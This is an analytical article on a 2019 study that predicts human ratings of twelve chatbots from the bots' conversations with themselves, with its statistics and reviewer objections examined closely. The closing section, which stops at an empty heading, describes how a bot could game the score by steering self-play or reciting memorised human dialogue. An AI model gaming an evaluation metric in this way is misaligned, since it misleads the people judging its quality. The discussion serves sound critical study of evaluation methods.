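# The self-play method of Natasha Jaques and colleagues for approximating human evaluation of dialog systems

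## Why the authors wanted a substitute for human raters

An open-domain dialog system, or chatbot, converses on any subject and has no fixed task to complete. This makes it harder to evaluate than a booking system, which can be judged by whether it books the right table. A remark such as "I had a long day" has countless decent replies, and two good ones may have no words in common. Automatic scores that compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply, such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation, therefore track human opinion poorly. Researchers who want to know whether one chatbot is better than another mostly end up asking people, and they have to ask again whenever they change the chatbot.

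In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed a cheaper substitute for human raters. The bot talks to itself, and a formula fitted to earlier human ratings scores the transcript. Over the twelve bots in the study, the predictions correlated with the human ratings at r = .725. The researchers spend much of the paper defending the premise that the ratings worth predicting are the ones people give after a live conversation, and that the usual practice of judging isolated replies misses too much.

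The work came out of Rosalind Picard's Affective Computing group at the MIT Media Lab. The lab's *ELSA* page lists the paper under a project on "empathy learning, socially-aware agents", and the lab describes ELSA as a chatbot meant to be an empathetic companion that gets people talking about their day. That background probably explains why emotion is so prominent in a paper about measurement.

Asma Ghandeharioun, Judy Hanwen Shen and Natasha Jaques share equal credit as first authors, so the method is not Jaques's alone. Ghandeharioun's doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-Centered Optimality Criteria* (2021), describes each person's contribution. Jaques started the line of research, originally aiming to use reinforcement learning to draw positive responses from users, and implemented the extra emotional training that half the bots received. Ghandeharioun proposed and developed the self-play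 part and several of the measures in the formula. Shen ran the studies with paid raters and did the statistics. Craig Ferguson built the website, Noah Jones advised on the psychology of empathy and good conversation, and Agata Lapedriza and Picard gave guidance. Jaques is now at the University of Washington and Google DeepMind, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Natasha Jaques*. On the *Human-AI Interaction* page of her website, she writes that the team put bots in live conversation with people and then used self-play to "approximate human ratings with state-of-the-art accuracy".

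### Static and interactive evaluation

In static evaluation, people judge a bot's reply to a pre-written piece of conversation. In interactive evaluation, they chat with the bot and then rate it. In 2019, researchers usually used static evaluation, even when their stated goal was a bot that kept a consistent personality or stayed on topic over a long exchange. Interactive evaluation took place mainly in competitions such as the Alexa Prize.

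The paper opens with an example of what judging replies one at a time can hide. A user tells a bot "you're weird", and the bot answers "i'm sorry." On its own, that reply is fine, even rather good. But in the live chat it came from, the user had begun by saying that they felt sad, and the bot had answered "no." When the user insisted, the bot apologised twice and added that it didn't want to know. The user then called it weird and got another apology. The bot had fallen back on a stock phrase, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe as a common failure in this kind of system.

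An early version of the paper, from June 2019, calls the older procedure "single-turn evaluation". In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), Reviewer 1 objects strongly to the term and calls it a misnomer. Judges in earlier studies rated one reply at a time, but they also read several preceding turns. Older studies showed them two or three, and newer ones showed many more. Researchers limited the number of turns to avoid straining the judges' attention. The reviewer added that earlier researchers could hardly have shown the benefit of a longer memory if their judges had seen only one turn.

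The reviewer is right about the term "single-turn", since the paper's own definition of the procedure mentions a context of several sentences. But the example still holds. In the static test that the authors ran, the preceding turns came from a held-out part of the text corpus, so the bot wrote none of them, however many a judge read. A bot could answer "i'm sorry" to every context, and the rating form would have no question about this, because a judge can't rate diversity from one reply. Who wrote the history matters more than how many turns it contains, and the later version of the paper makes this clearer by replacing "single-turn" with "static". The NeurIPS area chair, who summed up the reviews, also counted the use of interactive settings among the paper's interesting directions.

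Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues have since made the same complaint about today's large language models. They find the standard single-turn tests inadequate for complex work such as software engineering, and they propose a test built around a dialogue with feedback.

### The twelve bots

All twelve bots are recurrent neural networks, which read text one item at a time and carry a running summary forward. They long predate today's language models, and their conversation is correspondingly poor. The authors took three existing designs:

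- HRED has one network that reads the words of each utterance, a second that updates once per utterance to keep track of the conversation, and a third that writes the reply.
- VHRED adds a random draw for each utterance, which lets the replies vary more.
- VHCR adds one further random draw that stays fixed for the whole conversation.

The authors trained each design on one of two datasets. The Cornell corpus contains two-speaker film conversations with a median length of three utterances. The other dataset contains 109,000 conversations from 2018 that the authors collected from Reddit's CasualConversation forum, with a median length of seven utterances.

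The authors built six bots, one for each combination of three designs and two corpora, and made each in a plain version and a version with what they call EI training (for "emotion" and "Infersent"). In the HRED design, the conversation-tracking network is meant to pick up things like topic and tone, but nothing forces it to. EI training adds that pressure by using two existing models to process every utterance. One, trained on a large Twitter corpus, detects emotion, and the other, Infersent, turns a sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small added network then has to reproduce both outputs from the internal state of the conversation tracker. It can succeed only if that state contains the information, so training pushes the tracker to encode it. After training, the bot no longer needs the two outside models. The authors also tried emotion alone and meaning alone,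 and which did better depended on the design and the corpus. However, they judged those variants only by automatic metrics, which is odd because they argue strongly against trusting such metrics.

Two of the three referees thought that EI training did not belong in the paper. Reviewer 2 thought the work should have been two papers and would have preferred the one about evaluation. Reviewer 3 raised a sharper concern about fairness. The authors were testing their way of measuring bots on a set of bots they had partly designed themselves, around the same ideas of sentiment and meaning, which could favor their method.

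### Collecting the live ratings

The team built a website, neural.chat, where participants could chat with a bot and vote individual replies up or down. After at least three turns, they could close the chat and rate it. Conversations averaged 5.43 turns. Some participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and others from the team's institution.

Participants answered five questions on seven-point scales, with 7 as the best rating. The questions, whose wording Ghandeharioun gives, covered the overall quality of the chat and how non-repetitive the replies were (diversity), how grammatical they were (fluency), how well they related to what the user had said (contingency), and whether they were supportive and emotionally appropriate (empathy). The text gives a total of 565 ratings, but the counts for the individual bots, which range from 36 to 56, add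 up to 566.

Raters scored all the bots near the bottom of the scale for quality, and the averages differed by less than one point, from 2.02 for the plain VHRED trained on films to 2.86 for the EI version of VHRED trained on Reddit. On the sum of the five scores, bots trained on Reddit did significantly better (p < .001), as did bots with EI training (p = .003), while the choice among HRED, VHRED and VHCR made no significant difference.

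Both p-values should be read loosely. Raters differed in how generous they were, so the authors repeated the comparison with each person's scores normalised, using only people who had rated ten or more chats. The EI bots still scored higher. That analysis used 301 ratings, more than half of the total, which came from at most thirty people. On the film corpus, the EI comparison may also partly reflect different settings, because the plain bots used settings from earlier publications and the EI bots used settings that the authors had tuned. For instance, the plain HRED trained on films had word-level networks of 400 units, against 1,000 in its EI counterpart. The settings match much more closely on Reddit, where the gains in quality range from 0.08 to 0.19 of a point.

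### What the static comparison found

For comparison, the authors ran the older method on the same bots. They sampled 100 contexts, had a plain bot and its EI counterpart each reply to them, and asked Mechanical Turk workers which reply was better or whether they tied. Six to eight workers judged each batch, all of them in the United States and all having first answered a set of training questions correctly. The table compares their quality judgments with the average ratings from live chat.

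| EI bot against plain bot | EI reply preferred | Plain reply preferred | Tie | Live quality, EI | Live quality, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, Cornell | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.8% | 2.35 | 2.18 |
| HRED, Reddit | 31.3% | 29.5% | 39.3% | 2.71 | 2.53 |
| VHRED, Cornell | 36.9% | 36.6% | 26.6% | 2.33 | 2.02 |
| VHRED, Reddit | 39.0% | 34.0% | 27.0% | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| VHCR, Cornell | 33.0% | 29.0% | 38.0% | 2.55 | 2.13 |
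| VHCR, Reddit | 33.7% | 27.3% | 39.0% | 2.69 | 2.62 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the static results noisy and hard to interpret, with reason. Between a quarter and two fifths of the verdicts were ties. Agreement between judges was very low. The median Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree fully, was .176 for the film bots and .120 for the Reddit bots. In 9% to 26% of examples, equal numbers of judges preferred each reply.

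The static test favoured the EI bot on quality in all six pairs, as the live ratings did. One pair was nearly tied in the static test (36.9 against 36.6), but no single live gap is decisive either, since the 90% confidence intervals overlap in every pair. A developer who only wanted to know whether EI training improved quality would have got the same answer from the static test, which the paper sets out to replace.

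Low kappa is also weaker evidence than it seems. Reviewer 1 pointed out that the paper reports kappa for static evaluation and Pearson's r for self-play, and that the two cannot be compared. Kappa measures whether two people give the same verdict on the same item. Pearson's r, as the paper uses it, measures whether two sets of averages rise and fall together across bots, and averages can be steady even when individual raters disagree. The live chats also have no kappa to compare with .176 and .120, because each conversation was rated only by the person who held it. A fair comparison would have given each bot a static score and correlated the twelve scores with the live ratings. The study's design ruled that out because static evaluation compared each EI bot only with its own plain version, which produced six preferences instead of twelve scores.

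The fluency ratings in the appendix are better evidence for the authors' view. In the static test, judges found the plain film-trained bots more fluent than the EI ones in all three designs, but in live chat the order reversed. For VHCR, static judges preferred the plain bot's fluency by 25.5% to 13.5%, with the rest tied, while people who had talked to the two bots gave the plain one 2.68 and the EI one 3.98, a gap far wider than the margins of error. The authors note the static result as an exception but give it little attention. One plausible reason for the reversal is that the static contexts were film dialogue, the kind of text these bots had trained on, and the authors had removed any context with a word outside the bots' vocabulary, whereas live users could type whatever they liked.

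There is a decent case for live ratings, but they are expensive. With about 47 ratings per bot, the 90% interval around an average quality score is roughly 0.3 of a point either way, which is larger than the average gain of 0.22 from EI training. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, so getting down to 0.1 would take about ten times as many, or more than 5,000 conversations for these twelve bots. A team that tunes a bot through dozens of versions would have to pay for ratings on that scale repeatedly, which is why the authors wanted to use the 565 ratings they already had to estimate the quality of bots that nobody had yet talked to.

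## How a bot's conversation with itself becomes a predicted rating

To approximate human evaluation, Jaques and colleagues needed a formula that could estimate the rating a person would have given any transcript, and a supply of transcripts that didn't depend on people.

### Eleven measures of a conversation

Ghandeharioun and colleagues reduce each conversation to eleven numbers, grouped under sentiment, semantics and engagement. They cite psychology research for each group.

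Four of the five sentiment measures use the emotion detector from EI training, which estimates how likely each of 64 common emojis is to go with a message. Jaques and colleagues gave every emoji a weight, higher for cheerful ones and lower for unhappy ones. The first measure is a sentiment score from -1 to +1, calculated by multiplying each probability by its emoji's weight and adding up the results. The second is how much the user's score changes after a bot reply, and the third is the slope between the score's lowest and highest points in the conversation. The fourth compares the emoji probabilities of the user's message with those of the bot's reply to see whether they match in tone. The fifth counts how often the user types "ha".

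This group of measures is based on the finding that humour can create solidarity between people. That finding supports counting laughter but has little bearing on the other four measures. Even the laughter count is crude, since it doesn't distinguish users laughing with the bot from users laughing at it.

The four semantic measures use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a sentence, and a model learns these lists so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. To compare two embeddings, a and b, the authors take their cosine similarity:

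$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

One measure applies this to the 4,096-number sentence embeddings that Infersent produces for the user's message and the bot's reply. The others use Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word its own embedding. They compare the two messages by averaging the word embeddings in each message, by keeping the most extreme value in each position across a message's word embeddings, or by pairing each word with its closest match in the other message and averaging those similarities.

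Jaques and colleagues expected similarity to be a good sign because people who match each other's language style tend to have more stable relationships, and groups whose members do so are more cohesive. The connection is loose because research on style matching mostly looks at small words such as pronouns and articles, while embeddings mainly capture topic and meaning.

The last two measures are for engagement. One checks the bot's replies for question words and question marks, because asking questions is an active-listening skill that researchers have linked to attentiveness and responsiveness. The other counts the words in the user's messages, on the assumption that interested people write more.

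EI training used both the emotion detector and Infersent, so half the bots had trained on the outputs of the same models later used to score them. This makes Reviewer 3's concern about fairness more concrete. But the advantage is indirect, because a bot can encode the emotion and meaning of an utterance and still reply badly.

To check whether the measures track people's ratings, Jaques and colleagues compared the 100 best-rated live conversations with the 100 worst. In the best ones, users wrote more, kept going for longer and expressed more positive feelings, and the bot's replies were closer in meaning to what the user had said. Many users left after expressing a negative feeling. These patterns are in the expected direction, but comparing the two extremes makes them look stronger than they are. In Ghandeharioun's thesis, the rank correlation between the user's sentiment and rated quality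 in live chat was .219, and the correlations for the other ten measures were all between -.07 and .07. With correlations this weak, the measures would have to be combined to predict ratings well.

### Fitting the formula

The authors combined the measures into what they call the hybrid metric, M_H:

$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i$$

Each M_i is one of the eleven measures, λ_i is its weight, and M_0 is a constant. Jaques and colleagues found the weights by linear regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. The actual ratings are the answers to the question about overall quality.

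An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the formula had only three measures, and that the regression had produced a constant of 2.0 and weights of .8 for sentiment, 1.0 for similarity and .2 for questions. A conversation that scored .25, .4 and .5 on these measures would get

$$M_H = 2.0 + (.8 \times .25) + (1.0 \times .4) + (.2 \times .5) = 2.7$$

on the seven-point scale.

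The authors fitted the formula twelve times, once for each bot, because a good prediction for a bot would prove little if its own ratings had helped set the weights. Each time, they set aside every human conversation with one bot, fitted the weights to the conversations with the other eleven, and used those weights only for the bot they had left out. Each fit in this leave-bot-out procedure still used more than 500 ratings. The procedure is a safeguard, but it never tests the formula on a completely new kind of bot, because the other eleven always include the left-out bot's counterpart with or without EI training, which has the same design and training corpus.

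The weights barely changed from one fit to the next, and the authors encourage other researchers to reuse them or adjust them to their own data. Some stability was to be expected, because any two of the twelve fits share ten of their eleven bots and therefore about nine tenths of their data.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also advise against interpreting the individual weights, because several of the measures overlap, most obviously the three Word2Vec measures. When two measures rise and fall together, a regression can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight, and predict about as well as if it had given both a small positive weight. Neither weight then indicates how much its measure matters. This does little harm to the predictions as long as the measures still move together in the data the formula is later used to score.

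### Self-play

The formula then scores conversations that the bot has with itself. The bot produces a line, the software feeds that line back to it as though a user had typed it, and the bot replies. Jaques and colleagues generated 100 of these conversations, each 10 turns long, for every bot.

The resulting conversations read oddly. In one sample, the EI version of HRED trained on Reddit says it is looking forward to seeing what it can do, then replies that this is a good idea. It then asks "how do you deal with people?", answers that it has been on Reddit for a long time, and adds that it is "in the same boat".

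Jaques and colleagues computed M_H for each of the bot's 100 transcripts, using the weights fitted on the other eleven bots. The bot's predicted rating is the average of these values. Averaging over 100 transcripts reduces the effect of chance in any single conversation, and generating the extra transcripts takes only computing time.

### The missing user

The method is weakest in the step from fitting to self-play. The weights come from conversations with people, and ten of the eleven measures involve the user, but self-play has no user. Ecosyste.ms' *Neural Chat*, which reproduces the README from an early copy of the released code, lists a script for the sentiment and semantic comparisons but none that runs self-play or computes M_H. However, the labels on the correlation charts in Ghandeharioun's thesis show where each measure comes from.

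| Measure | Source in live chat | Source in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | User's messages | Bot's own lines |
| Change in sentiment after a reply | User's messages | Bot's own lines |
| Slope between lowest and highest sentiment | User's messages | Bot's own lines |
| Laughter | User's messages | Bot's own lines |
| Number of words | User's messages | Bot's own lines |
| Match in emotional tone | User's message and bot's reply | Consecutive bot lines |
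| Sentence similarity | User's message and bot's reply | Consecutive bot lines |
| Word similarity (three versions) | User's message and bot's reply | Consecutive bot lines |
| Questions | Bot's replies | Bot's own lines |

Only the question measure is still computed from the same speaker's lines. The other measures keep their names and weights, but in self-play they measure something else. A user's good mood is some evidence that the bot has done something right, while cheerfulness in the bot's own lines is a feature of its writing style. In the invented example, a relentlessly upbeat bot could get the .25 for sentiment from its own lines and a predicted rating of 2.7. If it irritated real users enough to bring their sentiment down to -.25, the formula would give the live conversation 2.3.

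Fitting the weights directly to self-play transcripts would have avoided the mismatch, but the study had too few bots for that. Nobody rates individual self-play transcripts, so each bot would supply only one data point, its average human rating. With one bot left out, there would have been eleven data points for estimating eleven weights and a constant.

Some self-play measures predict human ratings surprisingly well. Across the twelve bots, people gave higher quality ratings to those with more positive sentiment in self-play (r = .716) and to those that wrote longer lines in it (r = .751). Presumably a bot that writes pleasant, fairly full replies to itself also writes them to people, who reply in the same way.

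Jaques and colleagues warn in an appendix that extreme similarity in sentiment or meaning, or constant questions, could backfire in self-play by making the replies less diverse, even though these qualities are useful with people. A reply that stays close to a person's last message suggests that the bot is paying attention, but if the bot wrote that message too, the conversation doesn't develop. People gave lower diversity ratings to bots whose consecutive lines matched more closely in tone (r = -.787) or meaning (r = -.594).

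The formula can't easily account for this because it applies the same weights in both settings. Two identical lines have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum. In the invented example, a bot that repeated itself would raise the similarity from .4 to 1 and its score from 2.7 to 3.3. Whether the real formula rewards repetition depends on the net effect of its several similarity weights.

Asking more questions in self-play correlated strongly with lower quality ratings (r = -.739). In live chat, the rank correlation between questions and quality was only .022, which offers little support for the claim that questions help in conversations with people.

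The Word2Vec measures also seem to lose much of their overlap in self-play. There, the version that averages word embeddings had a correlation of .695 with human quality ratings, the version that keeps extreme values had -.364, and the version that pairs up words had .055. Given these correlations, the first two measures can't correlate with each other above about .42. If the regression relied on the measures rising and falling together in live chat, its weights for them may be quite wrong for self-play.

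Reviewer 3 also raised the problem that self-play has no real user, asking whether it assumes the same persona on both sides and, if so, how it can represent real users, whose personas may be very different from each other. The paper has no good answer. A bot trained on film dialogue talks to something like a film character, and a bot trained on Reddit talks to something like a Reddit user. The simulated user is lonely, hostile or bored only if the bot happens to write that way.

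Self-play also gives each bot a different partner. The people who used the website varied too, but worse bots didn't get systematically worse partners. In self-play, a bot that writes dull lines also has to reply to dull lines. The NeurIPS area chair thought it would be much better if the system didn't control both sides, but still saw self-play as a cheap way to catch faults such as excessive repetition.

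### Repetition and familiar text

Jaques and colleagues checked for repetition afterwards. For each bot, they counted how many pairs of its 100 self-play conversations shared at least three consecutive turns, word for word. For the plain HRED trained on films, 19.49% of pairs did. For most of the other bots, the share was between 0 and about 2%, and they conclude that overlap isn't significant for most models.

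Percentages of pairs understate how many conversations involve repetition. A hundred conversations form 4,950 pairs, so 19.49% is 965 pairs, which must involve at least 45 conversations. Similarly, 2% of pairs must involve at least 15 of the 100 conversations. The table lists these minimums with the diversity ratings that people gave after live chats, where 7 is the least repetitive.

| Bot | Pairs with three identical turns in a row | Fewest conversations involved | Diversity rating from people |
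|---|---|---|---|
| HRED, Cornell, plain | 19.49% | 45 | 2.84 |
| HRED, Cornell, EI | 6.48% | 26 | 2.74 |
| HRED, Reddit, plain | 2.02% | 15 | 3.42 |
| HRED, Reddit, EI | 2.12% | 15 | 3.55 |
| The eight VHRED and VHCR bots | 0% to 0.16% | 0 to 5 | 3.57 to 5.00 |

The four bots that repeated themselves most in self-play are the four that people found most repetitive. This is good evidence for the area chair's view, and it comes from a simple count that isn't part of M_H. The bots' design probably explains the pattern. HRED lacks the random draws that VHRED and VHCR use to vary their replies, so it has less to stop it once it starts repeating itself.

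Jaques and colleagues found that the bots in the worst transcripts repeated "what?", "I don't know" or "I'm sorry" for several turns. A loop of "what?" is an awkward case for the formula because every line both counts as a question and repeats the previous line.

The authors also checked whether the bots copied from their training data. No self-play conversation had three consecutive turns that appeared in the bot's training corpus. Two consecutive turns did appear there in 58% of conversations from the plain film-trained HRED and 65% from its EI counterpart, compared with at most 12% for any other bot. The authors attributed this to short repeated lines such as "what?" and "hi".

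Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that self-play may work because it keeps the conversation close to the bot's training text. Live users make typing errors and mention people and things outside the bot's vocabulary, and the bot then tends to produce a placeholder for unknown words, which gives the sentiment and similarity measures little meaningful input. This is less likely when the bot reads only its own lines. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as one interpretation and didn't test it. It also fits poorly with their argument for live evaluation, which is that users can take a conversation wherever they like and so test whether the bot can cope with the unfamiliar. Self-play leaves out most of that test, and a bot that keeps repeating "what?" also stays close to familiar text.

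## How closely the predictions matched human ratings

In the June 2019 version of the paper, Ghandeharioun and colleagues report a correlation of .725 (p = .008) between the self-play score and the average human quality rating. In the final version, they give only r > .7 and p < .05. They also write that the score correlates above .7 with all the human ratings, and that correlations for earlier automatic metrics stayed below .5.

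The claim about all the human ratings is wrong, because the charts in Ghandeharioun's thesis give a separate correlation for each of the five questions that people answered, and only those for quality and empathy pass .7. The charts also give two rank correlations, which Reviewer 1 had recommended in the NeurIPS reviews of Ghandeharioun and colleagues as more robust because they don't assume a straight-line relationship. Spearman's compares the bots' positions when ranked by the score and by human ratings. Kendall's is the number of pairs of bots that the score puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Twelve bots form 66 pairs, so Kendall's figure is easy to convert back into a count of pairs.

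| Human rating | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the right order, of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | .725 | .678 | .455 | 48 |
| Empathy | .834 | .755 | .545 | 51 |
| Diversity | .640 | .636 | .485 | 49 |
| Fluency | .455 | .420 | .182 | 39 |
| Contingency | .263 | .161 | .121 | 37 |

The rank correlations show the same pattern as the Pearson correlations but are a little lower. For quality, the score ordered 48 of 66 pairs as people did, compared with about 33 expected from guessing.

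With twelve bots, a Pearson correlation has to reach .576 to be significant at the 5% level, so the results for fluency and contingency could easily be due to chance. The weak result for contingency is a problem because contingency, or relevance to what the user had said, was the rating most closely tied to overall quality across the live chats (.682). Four of the eleven measures in the formula compare the meaning of consecutive messages, which should help predict contingency, but in self-play the sentence-similarity measure correlated with it at -.112. The predictions matched empathy ratings much better, probably because empathy goes with a cheerful tone. The sentiment of a bot's own lines correlated with its empathy rating at .852, and the number of times it wrote "ha" at .862.

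### What twelve bots can show

The paper gives no interval around its main correlation, but Fisher's transformation supplies one. It converts r into a quantity z whose sampling error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of data points, n:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.725}{.275}=.918,\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{9}}=.333$$

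The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is .265 to 1.571, which converts to a 95% interval for r of about .26 to .92. Squaring r shows that a straight line through the scores would explain about 53% of the variation in average quality. Both results were calculated here from the published r.

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. Even this interval may be too narrow, because it is calculated as if the twelve bots were independent, when they are six closely related pairs.

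The twelve average quality ratings also lay within one point of each other, with 90% intervals of .25 to .39 of a point either way. Of the 30 pairs of bots trained on the same corpus, only one had a gap in quality larger than the combined margin of error, and with so many comparisons, a few such gaps would turn up by chance. The ratings can be used to separate groups of bots, but not to tell which of two closely rated bots is better, so they can't be used to check whether the score ranks such pairs correctly.

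This noise also limits how well any predictor could have done. If every rating were independent, the published intervals would imply that sampling error accounts for about half of the variation among the twelve averages. Even a perfect measure of each bot's true quality would then have a correlation of only about .7 with those averages. This rough figure is probably too low, since many people rated several bots and differences in their generosity partly cancel out. Still, a correlation of .725 is about as high as a study of this size could be expected to produce, and part of the 47% of variation that the score leaves unexplained is due to noise in the ratings.

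Correlation also doesn't measure how close the predictions were to the actual ratings. If every prediction were two points too high, r would still be .725. The formula's output looks like a rating out of seven, but the paper doesn't report the prediction error in points, so the evidence concerns only the bots' relative positions.

### The training corpus as a predictor

A good score should predict human ratings better than a simple rule of thumb, such as guessing a bot's rating from its training corpus. The corpus made a large difference to the ratings of these bots. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' analysis of variance on the summed ratings, the F statistic, which measures the variation between groups against the variation within them, was 30.8 for the corpus and 9.0 for EI training.

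So suppose that a predictor knows only one thing about each bot, whether it trained on Reddit. The six Reddit bots averaged 2.684 for quality and the six film bots 2.261, and the standard deviation, s, of all twelve averages is .254. For a yes-or-no variable that splits the bots into equal halves, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\bar q_{\text{Reddit}}-\bar q_{\text{films}}}{2s}=\frac{2.684-2.261}{2\times .254}\approx .83$$

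That is higher than the .725 from self-play, and it takes no transcripts, emotion detector or formula.

The comparison slightly favours the corpus label, because the label uses every bot's rating, while the score's weights for predicting a bot's rating come only from conversations with other bots. Under the same leave-bot-out procedure, the label predicts each bot's quality as the average rating of the other five bots trained on the same corpus. These predictions correlate with the actual ratings at .75, still marginally better than the score.

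The score correctly predicted which bot had the higher quality rating in 48 of the 66 pairs. Of these pairs, 36 compare a Reddit bot with a film bot, and the Reddit bot has the higher rating in 35 of them. Always choosing the Reddit bot in those 36 pairs, and guessing at random in the other 30, would get 50 right on average.

The score may still measure more than which corpus a bot was trained on. With so few bots, the gap between .83 and .725 means little. The formula also had no access to the corpus label, so detecting the difference from transcripts alone would be a success. Nobody could have been certain beforehand that people would prefer the Reddit bots, and a score that detects such a difference without new ratings is useful to a team choosing between corpora.

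It is much less useful to a team comparing versions of a bot trained on the same text, which is the more common situation in development. That team needs to know whether the score still tracks quality when the corpus is held fixed, which depends on how strongly the score correlates with the corpus. If that correlation is .87, the corpus accounts for the whole result (.87 × .83 is about .72), and the score has no remaining relationship with quality. If it is lower, the score also tracks differences in quality that the corpus doesn't explain.

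The paper reports correlations for the score but doesn't list the twelve predicted values, so readers can't use its tables to run the direct test, which is to calculate the correlation separately within each corpus. With only six bots per corpus, a correlation would have to exceed .81 to be significant. The test could therefore confirm a strong relationship, but a nonsignificant result wouldn't rule out a moderate one.

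### Earlier automatic metrics

The paper's own tables don't support the comparison with previous metrics, which are said to have stayed below .5 and so make the score look like a large advance. The tables list several older metrics for each bot. One is perplexity, which measures how badly a bot predicts the next words in held-out text, so lower is better. Across the twelve bots, it correlates with average quality at -.85. Another is the embedding average, which compares a bot's reply with the reference reply by averaging the word embeddings in each. It correlates with quality at .87.

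| Predictor | Correlation with average quality across the twelve bots |
|---|---|
| Self-play score, M_H | .725 |
| Number of times the bot writes "ha" in self-play | .811 |
| Trained on Reddit or not | .83 |
| Perplexity | -.85 |
| Embedding average | .87 |

The correlations for the corpus, perplexity and the embedding average were calculated from the published averages. The correlation for "ha" comes from Ghandeharioun's thesis and is biased upward, because "ha" was chosen after the fact as the best of eleven measures.

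The discrepancy most likely arose because Jaques and colleagues calculated the two sides of their comparison differently. The thesis gives a rank correlation of only -.151 between perplexity and quality, but the correlation is -.89 when calculated from the twelve bots' averages. The published figure must therefore come from other data, presumably individual conversations, where one person's rating of one chat is much harder to predict. Averaging strengthened the correlation reported for the self-play score but apparently wasn't used for the older metrics.

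The correlation of -.85 doesn't make perplexity a good measure of conversation. Perplexity depends on the text being predicted, and the film bots and Reddit bots had different test texts, so the difference in corpus again accounts for much of the correlation. It weakens to -.41 within the film bots and -.58 within the Reddit bots. Both are in the expected direction, but with only six bots in each group, neither is significant. A fair comparison would also have tested the self-play score within each group.

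The paper's other benchmark, a correlation of r = .44, has a similar problem. Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite it for a state-of-the-art model trained to predict human judgments, and the thesis calls it the best before their work. The model is ADEM, which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*. It is a neural network that reads a Twitter conversation, a bot's reply and a reference reply written by a person, and predicts how appropriate people will find the bot's reply. Lowe and colleagues collected scores for 4,104 replies, trained the network on 2,872 and tested it on 616, where its predictions correlated with human scores at .436.

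ADEM's correlation was measured over single replies, each with one human score, while the self-play score was compared with averages of about 47 ratings. Averages are easier to predict because they smooth out much of the variation caused by things like a rater's mood or an unusually lucky reply.

Lowe and colleagues also report a correlation of .954 between ADEM's scores and human ratings when the scores are averaged for each source of replies. This figure, not .44, is the one comparable to .725. It doesn't show that ADEM was better, because there were only four sources, one of them human, and the 95% interval by Fisher's method runs from about -.09 to almost 1.

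Self-play compares better with ADEM on two other points. ADEM needs a reference reply for every context, and self-play doesn't. ADEM also did badly with unfamiliar systems. Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out the replies from one source and then testing it on those replies. The correlation averaged .130, and for one of the sources it was .027. These are also single-reply correlations, so they aren't directly comparable with .725. Still, leaving out the system under test is the right kind of check for a tool meant to judge new bots, and the self-play study used it to get its main result.

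ADEM later proved to be an unreliable benchmark. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested it on deliberately altered replies and found that even reversing the word order could distort its scores. In a post on ML Retrospectives, one of ADEM's creators recalls that most of its predictions fell between 2 and 3 on its five-point scale, and says it is unclear how well anyone should expect a dialogue-scoring model to perform.

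### The overlap between the score and EI training

Reviewer 3's concern about fairness applies directly to the main correlation. The EI bots were trained on the same two models that the score uses. If that training raised their scores for reasons unrelated to good conversation, the test would be partly circular.

The predictions were compared with human ratings, and people also preferred the EI bots, so the bots' success wasn't an artifact of the formula. Human ratings also set the formula's weights, so a measure unrelated to people's opinions in live chat would tend to get little weight.

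Their preference had exceptions. On the film corpus, people found the EI versions of HRED and VHRED less empathetic than the plain ones, even though the EI training was supposed to help with emotion. The ratings may also not have been fully independent. The paper's example of the chat screen labels the bot "EI VHRED reddit". If participants saw such labels, most workers on Mechanical Turk would not have understood them, but some of the people recruited from the researchers' own institution might have.

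A more serious difficulty is that the score may have agreed with the human preference for EI bots for the wrong reason. Whether a bot had EI training correlates with its average quality at .43, so a score that gave EI bots undeserved extra credit would have matched people better in this study. Because the study has equal numbers of bots in every combination, the shares of variation explained by corpus and EI training can be added. The corpus explains 69% of the variation in average quality and EI training another 19%, which leaves only 12% for all other differences between the bots.

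Reviewer 3 asked how the authors could be sure that their method would not contradict human judgment when applied to a different set of alternatives. Testing twelve bots that differ mainly in two known ways can't establish this. The correlation across the six plain bots would at least have removed EI training from the comparison, although six is a very small sample. Reviewer 2 asked why the authors hadn't tried the metric on existing public datasets, which contain conversations they had not influenced. A more convincing test would use other teams' bots, with designs and training texts that weren't used to develop the formula, and enough human ratings of each bot to distinguish those of similar quality.

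## What happens when the score is optimised or the partner is replaced

The twelve bots in the 2019 study had finished training before anyone computed their self-play scores. Reviewer 1 of the NeurIPS paper by Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked what would happen once people built bots to do well on the score. In self-play the bot writes both sides, so it can stick to questions it answers well. Reviewer 1 also described a cruder cheat, in which a bot ignores the opening line and recites a human conversation memorised from its training data. The transcript would read well because people wrote it, but it would not show how the bot treats a live user.

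Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making the outputs that earn a reward more likely, so a bot trained on the score would learn whatever raises it, including tricks. Even without such training, a team that repeatedly checks the score and keeps the highest-scoring version is optimising for it. Reviewer 1 wanted metrics to withstand gaming from the outset.

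### The replies to the gaming objection

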